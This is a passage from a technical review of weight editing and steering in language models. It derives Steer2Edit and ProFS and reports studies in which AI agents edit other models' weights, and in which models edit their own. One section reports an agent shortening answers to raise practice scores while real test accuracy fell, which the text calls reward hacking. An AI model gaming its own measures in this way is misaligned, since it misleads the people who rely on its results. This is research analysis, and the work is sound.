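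Suppose we want to protect the key (0, 1) while editing the output for the key (1, 1). With C equal to the identity, ROME would change the output for (0, 1) by half as much as the output for (1, 1). The projection P = [1 0; 0 0] makes the edit ignore the second coordinate, so the output for (0, 1) stays the same. However, the projection also prevents any edit from changing the output for a key that lies wholly within the protected directions.

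The protection is only approximate in practice, because keys have at least a small component along almost every direction. Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if the protected keys have very little component along it (an eigenvalue of K₀K₀ᵀ below 0.01). *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the resulting leakage in Llama 3 8B and found that it grew with repeated edits, often exceeding MEMIT's.

All three formulas need a key. A fact has an obvious one because the prompt names its subject, but a behaviour such as refusal does not, because it has to appear on many different prompts. Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit to refusal by taking keys from harmful prompts and values from refusals, but the edit had almost no effect. They attribute this to an overly restrictive projection, but they also edited only one MLP block, which could also explain the failure.

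### Steer2Edit: from a steering vector to an edit

Sun and colleagues' own method, Steer2Edit, starts from the output side and builds on *ThinkEdit* (2025), which removed a "short reasoning" direction from the output projections of a few attention heads. Steer2Edit can strengthen or weaken a direction, and it calculates the size of the change for each head and MLP neuron.

The direction is a steering vector. For each attention or MLP block, Sun and colleagues average the block's output over the tokens of each response, then calculate

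v = average over responses that show the behaviour − average over responses that don't

For safety, v is calculated by subtracting helpful answers to ordinary questions from refusals of harmful ones. For shorter reasoning, it is calculated by subtracting the longest 5% of the model's solutions from the shortest 5%. In the safety comparison, the prompts differ as well as the responses, so v may partly represent harmful subject matter rather than refusal.

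Each component then gets an update

ΔW = λ u kᵀ

where u and k have length 1 and λ sets the size.

**Output direction.** The edit should change the output only along v. For any direction z perpendicular to v, this requires

zᵀ ΔW h = λ (z · u)(k · h) = 0 for every input h

Some inputs have k · h ≠ 0, so z · u must be zero. The only vectors perpendicular to every such z are multiples of v, which gives u = v̂ = v/‖v‖.

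**Input direction.** The edit should act most on the inputs where the component already contributes to the behaviour. That contribution is s(h) = v · Wh = (Wᵀv) · h, and the edit changes it by Δs(h) = λ‖v‖(k · h). Sun and colleagues choose the k that makes the correlation between s and Δs as strong as possible. This is k = Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖, because Δs is then a constant multiple of s and the correlation is 1 or −1.

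With both directions in place, the edit turns out to do something simple:

ΔW h = (λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖) (v̂ · Wh) v̂

The edit multiplies the part of the component's output that lies along v̂ by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖ and leaves the rest unchanged. A positive λ amplifies that part, and a small negative λ shrinks it. Setting λ = −‖Wᵀv̂‖ removes it, and a more negative λ reverses its direction.

**Importance score.** To decide which components to amplify, Sun and colleagues calculate

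g = cos(v, Wμ)

where μ is the component's average input. The score is positive if the component's average output points towards the behaviour and negative if it points away. Using the cosine ignores the length of the output, so layers that write large vectors don't dominate.

**Edit size.** The sizes λᵢ for all the components together maximise

Σᵢ gᵢλᵢ − ρ Σᵢ [α|λᵢ| + ((1 − α)/2) λᵢ²]

The first sum rewards amplifying components with positive scores and weakening those with negative ones. On its own it would make the edits infinitely large. The |λ| penalty sets weak edits to exactly zero, and the squared penalty restrains strong ones. Because each component has its own terms, the problem splits into one small problem per component. For positive λ, the derivative is zero when

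g − ρα − ρ(1 − α)λ = 0

The negative case is a mirror image, and if |g| is no larger than ρα, the best size is zero. All of this fits into one soft-threshold rule:

λ = sign(g) max(|g| − ρα, 0) / [ρ(1 − α)]

With ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, both ρα and ρ(1 − α) equal 0.2. A score of 0.5 gives a size of (0.5 − 0.2)/0.2 = 1.5, a score of −0.3 gives −0.5, and a score of 0.1 gives 0. These sizes depend heavily on ρ, and halving it would change them to 4, −2 and 0.

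The method needs no gradient descent, but its derivation does not set ρ or α, so Sun and colleagues tune them by search. They start with five values each for α, ρ for attention and ρ for MLP neurons, which makes 125 combinations. They discard the combinations that break the model on 20 simple prompts, refine the search around the promising ones, and rank the results by the target behaviour on held-out data.

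### What the rule does to one neuron

For an MLP neuron, W is a single column w (the neuron's value vector) and the input is a single number, its activation. There is no input direction to choose, so k is just +1 or −1, whichever matches the sign of w · v. The score g has the sign of w · v times the sign of the average activation μ. When we multiply λ by k, the sign of w · v cancels, which leaves

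Δw = sign(μ) |λ| v̂

The neuron's average output therefore changes by |μ||λ| v̂. This always points towards the behaviour, whether the neuron originally promoted or opposed it.

With v̂ = (1, 0), μ = 0.5 and the same ρ and α as before, a neuron with w = (3, 4) has a score of 0.6, so λ = 2 and w becomes (5, 4). Its average output moves from (1.5, 2) to (2.5, 2), a shift of (1, 0). A neuron with w = (−3, 4) has a score of −0.6, so λ = −2 and w becomes (−1, 4). Its average output moves from (−1.5, 2) to (−0.5, 2), also a shift of (1, 0).

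The size of the edit depends on the angle of w but not on its length. A neuron with w = (−0.3, 0.4) also has a score of −0.6 and gets the same edit, so w becomes (1.7, 0.4). Sun and colleagues describe a negative λ as suppressing a component, but this edit changes the neuron from weakly opposing the behaviour to strongly promoting it.

The guarantee also holds only on average. In models such as Gemma 4, where a neuron's activation can be negative, the edit pushes away from the behaviour on any token where the activation has the opposite sign to its average.

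### How the edit differs from steering

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put steering and weight changes into one equation. If part of a model computes Wh + b, steering changes the constant b and a weight edit changes W. Splitting the edit's input into its average and the deviation from it gives

ΔW h = ΔW μ + ΔW (h − μ)

The first term is a constant, exactly like a steering vector. The second term, which is the only thing an edit adds to steering, varies from token to token and averages to zero.

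Suppose the neuron with w = (3, 4) has an activation of 1 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest. The edit adds (2, 0) to the output on the active half and nothing on the rest. A steering vector with the same average effect would add (1, 0) on every token. The edit is better targeted if the neuron is active on the tokens where the output should change. If the activation barely varied, the edit and the steering vector would be almost identical, as with the four near-constant values that Syed found in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

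Editing and steering also differ in what they can change. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that changing an MLP block's output matrix affects only what the block adds to the residual stream. An intervention after the block acts on the sum of that addition and what was already there, and usually can't treat the two separately. Training both kinds of change together performed up to 3.8% better than either alone. However, their interventions were learned functions of the input, which makes them more flexible than a fixed steering vector.

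A weight edit still faces the attribute–utility trade-off even when its effect depends on the input. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and localised weight updates in two models and found similar curves for all three. The model's preference for the target concept first rose roughly linearly and then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Steer2Edit achieved better trade-offs than steering in Sun and colleagues' tests, but the advantage may come from which components it edits rather than from editing weights. They acknowledge that they didn't keep the chosen components the same when comparing it with more selective steering methods.

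### Does one direction capture the behaviour?

An average direction can be a poor match for individual prompts. If a behaviour requires a push along (1, 0) on some prompts and (0, 1) on others, the average points halfway between them and has a cosine of only 0.71 with each. If the two pushes are opposite, they cancel in the average.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested mean-difference vectors for 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B Chat. The vectors worked more reliably when the differences being averaged pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour separated cleanly along v. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found a clear example in corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction,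 where the desired directions formed several clusters.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*. They studied 20 concepts in three models and argue that a useful single direction often exists but takes a long search over layers and strengths to find. For the harder concepts, different wordings of the instructions gave similar directions for any one question, but the direction rotated from question to question. Concepts with more rotation tended to have a lower best steering score (correlation −0.46), but rotation explains only about a fifth of the variation in scores, so it is only a warning sign.

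Steer2Edit avoids part of the search because it calculates a separate vector for every block, but each vector is still an average over all the examples. Before making any edit, a developer could check how similar the individual differences are, using only the activations that went into v.

The vector also depends on the choice of labeler. Sun and colleagues had a second AI model relabel 408 answers as truthful or not, and its labels differed from the first model's on 16% of them. The edit calculated from the new labels still made Llama 3 8B more truthful, though slightly less so than the original edit, and it reduced utility less.

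### Does correlation find the right inputs?

The correlation argument shows that the edit follows what the component already does, but not that the component does it at the right times. Suppose an attention head pushes towards refusal whenever a prompt mentions killing, even if the prompt asks how to kill a process on a computer. Amplifying the head would also make it push harder towards refusing that harmless question. The correlation also can't be used to tell relevant components from irrelevant ones, because the formula gives every component a perfect correlation.

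Research on linear probes shows that a direction can predict a concept well but control it poorly. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the best direction for telling two groups apart is generally Σ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between their averages and Σ is the covariance within the groups. This direction can point well away from Δ. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later layers. The restricted probes steered much better than the original ones and detected the concept nearly as well, so the original probes must have relied partly on directions that predict a concept without influencing the output. Mean-difference vectors often steered about as well as the restricted probes, which supports Sun and colleagues' choice of v but doesn't show whether they chose the right k.

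ROME corrects its input direction with C⁻¹ to limit how much the edit disturbs ordinary text. Steer2Edit has no such correction, and no term in its objective measures the effect on unrelated tasks. To preserve utility, it relies on editing few components and on searching over ρ and α.

Sun and colleagues tested their choice of k against two alternatives, the average input μ and the direction to which W responds most strongly. They put the target behaviour and utility on scales from 0 to 1 and averaged over six models. The full method scored 0.786 for behaviour and 0.544 for utility. Using μ gave 0.761 and 0.406, which they attribute to edits that act on nearly every input. Using the strongest direction gave 0.589 and 0.592, preserving more utility but changing the behaviour less.

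However, these alternatives can affect the sign of the push as well as the choice of inputs. With k = μ, the average push is λ‖μ‖² v̂, which has the same sign as λ. A component that opposes the behaviour has a negative λ, so the edit makes it oppose the behaviour even more. The strongest direction of a matrix has an arbitrary sign, so some edits that use it may also push against the behaviour.

The results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking show that this matters. The full method gave solutions averaging 3,467 tokens with 79% accuracy, compared with 3,266 tokens and 51% for μ, and 5,351 tokens and 88% for the strongest direction. This model's edit changed only MLP neurons, for which there is no input direction to choose, so the differences can only have come from the sign and size of the edits. A fairer test would give every version the same average push and vary only the inputs that trigger it.

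### Can components be scored separately?

Steer2Edit's objective adds up the components' scores as though the effect of one edit didn't depend on the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this kind of assumption on a group of attention heads that complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Switching off the three main heads changed the model's margin in favour of the right name by only 0.28, because backup heads could still predict the name. Switching off all eleven main and backup heads changed it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67).

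For a random set of the same number of heads, the sum of the individual effects was close to the combined effect. Scoring components separately may therefore be reasonable for most of them but fail for those that have the same function. Heads with the same function are likely to write in similar directions, so Steer2Edit may well select them together. Its edits usually rescale part of a head's output rather than switch the head off, which could make the error smaller.

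Edits also interact across layers. Changing an early layer alters the average input μ, and therefore the score, of every later component. MEMIT deals with this by recomputing activations after editing each layer, but Steer2Edit calculates all its edits from the original model in one step. The search over ρ and α helps somewhat, because it tests the combined edit and can reject one that is too strong overall, but it can't correct the balance between individual components.

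### How much do normalisation and sparsity matter?

Sun and colleagues also changed how the method scores components and sets the sizes. The scores below are for the same six models and on the same scales as before.

| Version | Target behaviour | Utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.786 | 0.544 | 0.427 |
| Dot product v̂ · Wμ instead of the cosine | 0.413 | 0.094 | 0.039 |
| Hard cut-off that keeps equally many components | 0.606 | 0.447 | 0.271 |
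| No sparsity (α = 0) | 0.350 | 0.217 | 0.076 |

Without normalisation, the layers with the largest outputs received by far the largest edits. Qwen3-4B-Thinking then wrote an average of 21 tokens per problem and got almost everything wrong. But Sun and colleagues describe changing one part of the method while holding the others constant, and values of ρ and α that suit scores between −1 and 1 would be badly wrong for raw dot products, which can be any size. The experiment shows that scores need to be comparable across layers, but another way of scaling them might work as well as the cosine.

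Setting α to 0 removes the threshold, and the rule becomes λ = g/ρ. In the earlier example, the sizes change from 1.5, −0.5 and 0 to 1.25, −0.75 and 0.25. The strongest edit shrinks a little, but every weakly aligned component is now edited too, and a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. This dense edit destroyed several of the models, but on Gemma 2 2B it did slightly better than the full method on both truthfulness (57.95% against 56.97%) and utility (45.12% against 44.41%). The hard cut-off also did about as well as the full method on one model, OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, with 71.6% accuracy and 4,356 tokens against 72.1% and 4,445. A sparse edit with a soft threshold is therefore a good default, but not every model needs it.

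Damaging a model can evidently raise its truthfulness score, so the truthfulness results are harder to interpret than they appear in the table. The test checks whether a model gives a true answer a higher probability than a false one, so the model doesn't have to write anything sensible. The dense edit left Llama 3 8B with a score of zero on all three utility tests, yet its truthfulness score was 57.95%, compared with 53.06% for the full method and 40.3% for the unedited model.

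## Can an AI system find and write useful edits?

To use the editing formulas, a person has to notice what is wrong with a model, decide how to measure it and choose where to look. In weight-space programming, an AI model does this work. It inspects another network's weights, decides what to change and writes in the new values, without gradient descent. Takehi and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduced the term in November 2026. Their main result was repairing Qwen3.5-0.8B's thinking loops.

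### How GPT-6 Astra stopped the loops

The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Astra had a Python session with the weights loaded, but it couldn't calculate gradients or train anything. It could run the small model 50 times, each time on a batch of practice problems or on texts of its own. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the prompt named looping as a possible problem but didn't suggest a fix.

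The unedited model clearly got stuck in loops, and 93% of its answers on MATH-500 ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry describes from the published logs how Astra found a direction for this looping. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with some productive reasoning and a version that repeats itself. It ran all eight texts through Qwen and calculated a steering vector in the usual way, as the average residual stream for the looping texts minus the average for the productive ones. The loop direction u is this vector scaled to length 1.

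Astra then changed the value vectors w of MLP neurons in layers 15 and 19 (counting from 0, so the last layer is 23):

w ← w − α (u · w) u

With α = 1, the neuron no longer writes anything along u, and with a larger α its output along u reverses direction. If u = (1, 0), w = (0.5, 2) and α = 6, then w becomes (−2.5, 2), so the neuron pushes away from looping five times as hard as it used to push towards it. Astra chose the neurons and α by testing edits on fresh batches of practice problems.

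| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Every neuron, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every neuron, α = 2 | 43% |
| Every neuron, α = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The final edit used α = 6 on the 64 neurons in each layer that wrote the most along u in looping text. Each value vector has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. GSM8K rose from 13.8% to 67.1% and IFEval from 21.0% to 62.3%. The MATH-500 result held up when Barry and Syed reran the edited model and got 50.9% and 52.1%.

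Astra took about 10 hours to settle on the edit. It found u in 15 minutes, then spent about 8 hours and 28 of its 50 runs choosing the neurons and the strength. It used the last 17 runs to retest the finished edit.

It is less clear how well Astra would do on another attempt. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that the researchers tried each budget only once and that a larger budget didn't always help. With 25 runs of the small model, Astra's edit scored only 14.1% on MATH-500, and its IFEval score was 39.9%, below the 49.0% it had reached with 10 runs. Astra also barely improved Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, raising its mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

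### What did Astra contribute?

Barry realised that most of Astra's 8-hour search was unnecessary. The edit to a layer is ΔW = u vᵀ, with one number in v for each neuron, and a linear program can choose those numbers. Barry minimised

Σⱼ |vⱼ|

subject to

v · hₜ ≤ −δ for looping tokens, and |v · hₜ| ≤ ε for productive tokens

Here hₜ holds the neurons' activations at token t, δ is the smallest acceptable push away from looping and ε is the largest acceptable disturbance. No v satisfied every constraint, so the program allowed violations but penalised them. As in Steer2Edit, penalising absolute values sets most of the numbers to zero, so the program determines which neurons to edit as well as how strongly. Barry kept the eight neurons with the largest effect in each layer and solved the problem again for those. Each solution took about a minute.

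| Version | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Linear program with a direction from Qwen's own answers | 16,271 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

The linear program matched Astra's edit with one eighth as many changed weights. (Astra's count is slightly below 131,072 here because some weights didn't change after rounding.) A steering vector achieved the same result, so the repair doesn't depend much on which tokens receive the larger push. Choosing them well may still help, since Wang and colleagues improved on Astra's edit by keeping its direction and training the vector that sets the size of the push at each token.

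Astra's choice of direction and layers is harder to dismiss. Wang and colleagues found that a direction from Astra's short invented texts worked substantially better than one from Qwen's real answers. In Barry's table, the direction from real answers is about four points worse at mathematics but no worse at following instructions. Both of Barry's edits also used the layers Astra had picked. Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, built a more standard edit of the same form, using a direction from Qwen's real answers and the 64 neurons that wrote most along it. It reached 27.4% on MATH-500, compared with 51.7% for Astra's edit in the same evaluation.

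Critics of the MIT post mostly object to how it describes Astra's skill. The post presents frontier models as able to read and write weights "natively", beyond what its authors would expect from people. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that Astra worked from raw numbers alone in only three of the experiments, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. To repair Qwen, Astra wrote Python programs and ran the model, as a human engineer would. Even the small networks may have been easier to read than they seem. One task was to name the game a network had learned to play. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, plotted the first layer's weights with three lines of Python, which made the games recognisable.

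These objections seem right, but the result is still useful. Astra confirmed a fault, thought of a good way to measure it, ran sensible controls and produced a working repair without help. Somebody had to do those steps before the linear program could be used.

### How reliably do agents find good edits?

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra run 16 searches under similar rules. The searches covered seven benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen3.5, including three searches for mathematics on the small model. Each search allowed 50 requests to run the model, and Astra could submit the original weights if it didn't trust its edit. It did so in six searches, which the table marks with an asterisk. The second score in those rows is for an edit that Astra discarded.

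| Benchmark | 0.8B, before and after | 9B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8.35 → 37.80 | 97.70 → 97.35* |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 25.25 → 29.67 | 80.05 → 81.06* |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 10.57 → 10.81* | 34.57 → 33.46* |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 34.17 → 35.07* | 82.89 → 82.15* |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.40 → 58.12 | 89.30 → 91.14 |
| SciBench (science problems) | 1.38 → 18.49 | 72.46 → 75.49 |
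| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.54 → 3.08 |

The large gains are all on the small model, in mathematics, instruction following and science problems. On the 9-billion-parameter model the largest gain is 3 points, and the SciCode gain is one more correct program chain out of 65. Before editing, the small model scored about 25% on GPQA, which is what random guessing would score on four-option questions.

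The best mathematics edit changed a single neuron. Astra took the output-layer vectors for words of doubt, such as "Wait" and "However", and subtracted those for words of progress, such as "Therefore" and "Next". It scaled the difference to length 1 and subtracted it from the value vector of one neuron in the last layer. When that neuron has a positive activation, it now pushes Qwen towards words of progress and away from words of doubt. This edit changed 1,023 weights and raised accuracy by 29.45 points. Another search changed almost 2 million weights in the same matrix and raised accuracy by 27.30 points, and a third changed about 1 million and raised it by 5.00. The instructions differed between the three searches, so chance may not explain all of the difference in gains.

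The mathematics edit raised the SciBench score to 21.48%, which is higher than the score from the edit that Astra made for SciBench. This is easier to explain if all the edits mainly help the model finish its answers than if each one improves a particular skill.

Practice scores could be misleading. Astra rightly discarded one edit to the 9B model that raised accuracy on practice mathematics questions from 54.69% to 84.38% but slightly lowered the MATH-500 score. Astra chose its own practice questions and token limits, so the edit may have helped only under conditions harsher than those of the real test.

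Small samples also make it hard to tell whether an edit helped. If a model answers half of 512 questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5/512) ≈ 2.2 percentage points, about the size of the gains sought. In *Keel*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) found that Astra usually made no edit to a vision-language model (one that also takes images) when they asked it only to raise accuracy. Keel therefore gives several agents, working independently, a description of how the model fails and the goal of reducing that failure without a significant loss of accuracy. It then compares their edits on 1,000 questions that none of the agents saw.

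Fan and colleagues tested Keel on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, which also loop on questions about images. These are average scores over six image benchmarks.

| Version | 0.8B | 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, with thinking on | 48.2 | 65.2 |
| Budget forcing | 53.5 | 71.3 |
| Astra's edit from the MIT experiment | 55.0 | – |
| Keel | 56.1 | 72.3 |

Budget forcing, which changes no weights, closes the model's thinking shortly before the token limit and asks for an answer. This alone achieves most of the improvement. Keel's own contribution is smaller than it appears in the table, because on the 0.8B model it builds on Astra's earlier edit, and on the 2B model its score includes budget forcing. Keel's contribution still removes most loops on every benchmark and shortens the answers. Astra used only text to make its earlier edit, but that edit also raised the average score on images by 6.9 points.

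Keel's agents repeatedly traced the loops to the attention outputs of the middle layers. Removing the 0.8B agent's directions there more strongly eliminated more loops, and amplifying those directions caused more. Three of Hu and colleagues' searches on the same model independently edited the same head in layer 15. But editing MLP neurons in layers 15, 19 and 23 also worked, so the loops seem easy to disrupt from several places.

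Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, tested agents on a wider range of jobs. Their 42 tasks use networks from about 2,000 parameters to 7 billion, and they strictly limit how often an agent can run the network. The score for a task is

S = gain × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

where D is the loss on other abilities, u is the share of the allowed edit size that the agent used, and c is the share of its allowed runs. An edit that achieves half of the possible improvement but costs 10 points elsewhere scores at most 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

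| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing a network | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing a network from nothing | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

The agents were good at reading and writing small networks, but on language models, no agent came close to matching a repair fitted with gradients. GPT-6.1-sol did only 9 of the 13 repair tasks. The scores probably understate what the agents can do. Marasini and colleagues gave zero to every run that their automatic checks flagged, including 11 of Opus's 77 runs, and had not yet reviewed any of the flagged runs. For half of the tasks, the reference solution also used something the agents lacked, such as gradients, so an agent may have had no way to find it.

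### What happens when the fault isn't a loop?

In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which a small model fails for different reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 edited Qwen3.5-0.8B to make it better at reading Arabic and English handwriting, transcribing documents in both languages, extracting Arabic tables and solving visual mathematics problems. Each task had two runs with different budgets, and the researchers kept the test questions on a separate machine.

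English documents improved the most, with the rate of wrong characters falling from 0.67 to 0.36. Qwen could already read the pages, but it tended to begin its answer with web-page code, and the edit corrected that first token. For English handwriting, the rate of wrong words fell from 0.35 to 0.20, while the rate of wrong characters barely changed. The agent noticed that the reference texts put a space before every punctuation mark and wrote an edit that made Qwen do the same. A simple text-replacement rule would have raised the practice score by more.

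The Arabic handwriting task tested a skill the model lacked. Opus calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's most likely token would raise the probability of the correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30. The smaller-budget edit reduced the character error rate from 0.82 to 0.66, apparently by making the model more consistent on text it could already partly read. The larger-budget edit increased the rate to 0.90. None of the twelve runs ended with an edit to the part of the network that processes images. Hennara and colleagues note that gradient training does teach small models of this kind to read Arabic.

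The mathematics edits made the model less accurate. During practice, answers were limited to 256 tokens, and about two thirds reached that limit, so Opus worked on making them shorter. This raised the practice score by 4.3 points. On the private test, accuracy fell from 24.8% to 19.9% with the smaller token budget and to 17.1% with the larger one, because harder problems needed the reasoning that the edit had cut. This is the same reward hacking seen in reinforcement learning, although the method involves no training.

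### Can a model edit itself?

Several of Keel's developers also tested whether a model could repair its own weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 its graded answers, a Python session and 20 chances to run itself. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. An edit from a second session reached 61.3%, and both gains were highly significant. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions.

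Its mistakes look much like those of smaller models in the same family. In one example, the original model repeated a sentence 549 times and never answered. After the best edit, fewer answers ran out of tokens. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But each session started from the original weights, so later improvements did not build on earlier ones.

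The same researchers argue that self-editing emerges with scale. The 2B model made no edit, the 4B model withdrew edits that had left it unable to solve any problems, and the 9B model submitted an edit that cut its score from 47.5% to zero. These results are weaker evidence for an effect of scale than they look, because the 27B model also withdrew its edit in its one session at the token limit the smaller models had. It succeeded only after the researchers lowered the stated limit from 16,384 to 4,096 tokens, which left time for more tests.

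Model size made a clearer difference when the models had to repair a damaged copy of themselves. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise about 200 times as large as its usual weights, and none of the damaged copies could solve any problems. Only the 27B model improved its copy, raising its accuracy to 33.0% on mathematics problems and restoring 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks. The smaller models couldn't fix the fault even though it was easy to locate, since weights that large should stand out in simple statistics.

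An even smaller model can improve itself if other software runs most of the process. In *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B proposed changes to its own weights in a fixed format, and an outer program kept only those that raised its practice scores. The best results were 62.2% on GSM8K, up from 11.8%, and 32.2% on MATH-500, up from 7.0%. One edit more than tripled the MATH-500 score by changing 16 numbers that control how quickly information from earlier text fades in the first layer.

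The model showed little understanding of what it was doing, and 69% of its 11,580 proposals were invalid. When the list of matrices started with the first layer, 62% of its valid edits changed that layer, compared with 2.9% when the list was in random order. It explained one edit with the sentence "The cost of one chair is $11", which it had copied from a practice answer. Its best runs also benefited from luck. The six runs per test that the researchers had picked in advance gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

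Ling and colleagues then replaced the model with a program that proposed random edits. On GSM8K, the best random search reached 32.8%, and the best self-editing run under the same selection rules reached 31.9%. On MATH-500, self-editing reached 17.3%. Random search found nothing with the same budget, but reached 13.6% with a budget about 70% larger. Evidently, an agent can sometimes fix looping without diagnosing it, as long as something checks the result.

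### Do edits free an ability or add one?

Takehi and colleagues concluded that their edit removed an obstacle and didn't give Qwen any ability it lacked. Yang and colleagues tested this by trying to get the same answers from the unedited model. In their evaluation, switching off the model's thinking mode raised its MATH-500 score from 7.6% to 48.6%, which is 93% of the gain from Astra's edit. On GSM8K, it recovered 82% of the gain.

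A higher score doesn't show which problems a model can solve, so they also tested the unedited model on the problems where it always looped. They gave it 32 attempts at each, using eight ways to stop loops without changing the weights, such as forcing an answer or raising the temperature. Of the edited model's correct answers, 97.7% on MATH-500 and 99.3% on GSM8K were to problems that the unedited model could also solve.

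Yang and colleagues tested whether the few remaining problems were evidence of a new ability. When they compared equal numbers of finished answers, the unedited model with thinking off solved more problems than the edited model, by 21 on MATH-500 and 18 on GSM8K. To check that the test could detect a real addition, they trained a copy of Qwen on solutions from the 9B model. The test detected the addition on GSM8K but not on MATH-500, so the GSM8K result is the stronger evidence. On the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, the comparison was inconclusive and could not rule out an addition of up to eight problems.

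A single answer from the edited model was still more likely to be right than one from the best alternative setting, by 3.1 points on MATH-500 and 9.3 on GSM8K. A majority vote over several answers with thinking off removed this advantage on both tests without using more tokens.

Edits can add something new when the editor knows exactly what to write. ROME can insert a fact, and Opus taught Qwen an unusual rule for spaces. In another MIT experiment, Astra wrote a small network from scratch to play the video game Breakout. According to Maier, the network averaged 517 points, while one trained with PPO for 500 million steps averaged 25. But Astra had first worked out a strategy of calculating where the ball would land and moving the paddle there, and then turned that strategy into weights. Nobody knows how to write down the skill of reading Arabic handwriting or solving competition mathematics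 in this way, and none of these studies shows a language model gaining such a skill from an edit.

Ideally, an agent would recognise a missing skill before it spent hours on a repair. WeightBench tests this with five tasks that mix impossible edits with difficult but possible ones. The three Claude models all scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give.

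## Can an edit replace a training stage?

An edited model can be much better than the original and still worse than a model trained for the same purpose. Only a few studies have tried both methods on the same target, and some of them compared the edit with a weak training run.

### Deleting toxic directions instead of running DPO

DPO learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, used the same kind of data to calculate an edit. Each pair consists of a harmless text and a toxic version of it. Their method, ProFS, looks for the few directions in which the toxic versions differ from the harmless ones and deletes those directions from the MLP blocks. At each edited layer it takes three steps:

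1. Subtract the activations for each harmless text from those for its toxic version. Then remove the part of every difference that lies along μ, the average activation for harmless text.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the k directions v₁, …, v_k that account for most of what is left.
3. Replace the matrix of value vectors W with W′ = (I − P)W, where P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + v_k v_kᵀ.

The last step removes the part of each neuron's output that lies along those directions, as Astra's loop edit with α = 1 did for a single direction.

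For GPT-2 medium, the researchers deleted two directions from each of layers 15 to 24. The tokens that best match these directions are mostly swear words, whereas μ matches commas and words such as "the". Without the part of the first step that protects μ, the toxicity score fell from 48.0 to 9.9 out of 100, but the model wrote nonsense. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, rose from 29.7 to 94.9. With μ protected, toxicity fell to 26.8 and perplexity rose only to 32.5.

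Uppaal and colleagues argue that the edit is like a single DPO step with the noise removed. They treat each activation as a sum:

x_toxic = aμ + t + c + noise

x_harmless = a′μ + c + noise

Here t is the toxic part and c is the context the two texts share. Subtracting one text's representation from the other's removes c, and the rest of the first step removes μ, which leaves t and some noise. If t always lies in the same few directions, the decomposition can identify them.

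For DPO, they consider a simplified model with one trainable matrix W, in which a token's score is o · Wx and o is the token's output vector. The first DPO step then changes W in proportion to

average of (o_harmless x_harmlessᵀ − o_toxic x_toxicᵀ)

This also contains t, but mixed with context and noise, so DPO needs many pairs before the noise averages out.

The argument has two weaknesses. It leaves out terms from the softmax, which cancel only if the two activations are equal. The toxic directions it derives are also on the input side of W, while the edit deletes them from the output side. A measurement of actual DPO gradients provides better evidence. The toxic directions accounted for clearly more of the first gradient than of a random matrix, especially in later layers, and their share grew with the number of preference pairs.

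The edit also needed far less data. These are toxicity scores for GPT-2 medium:

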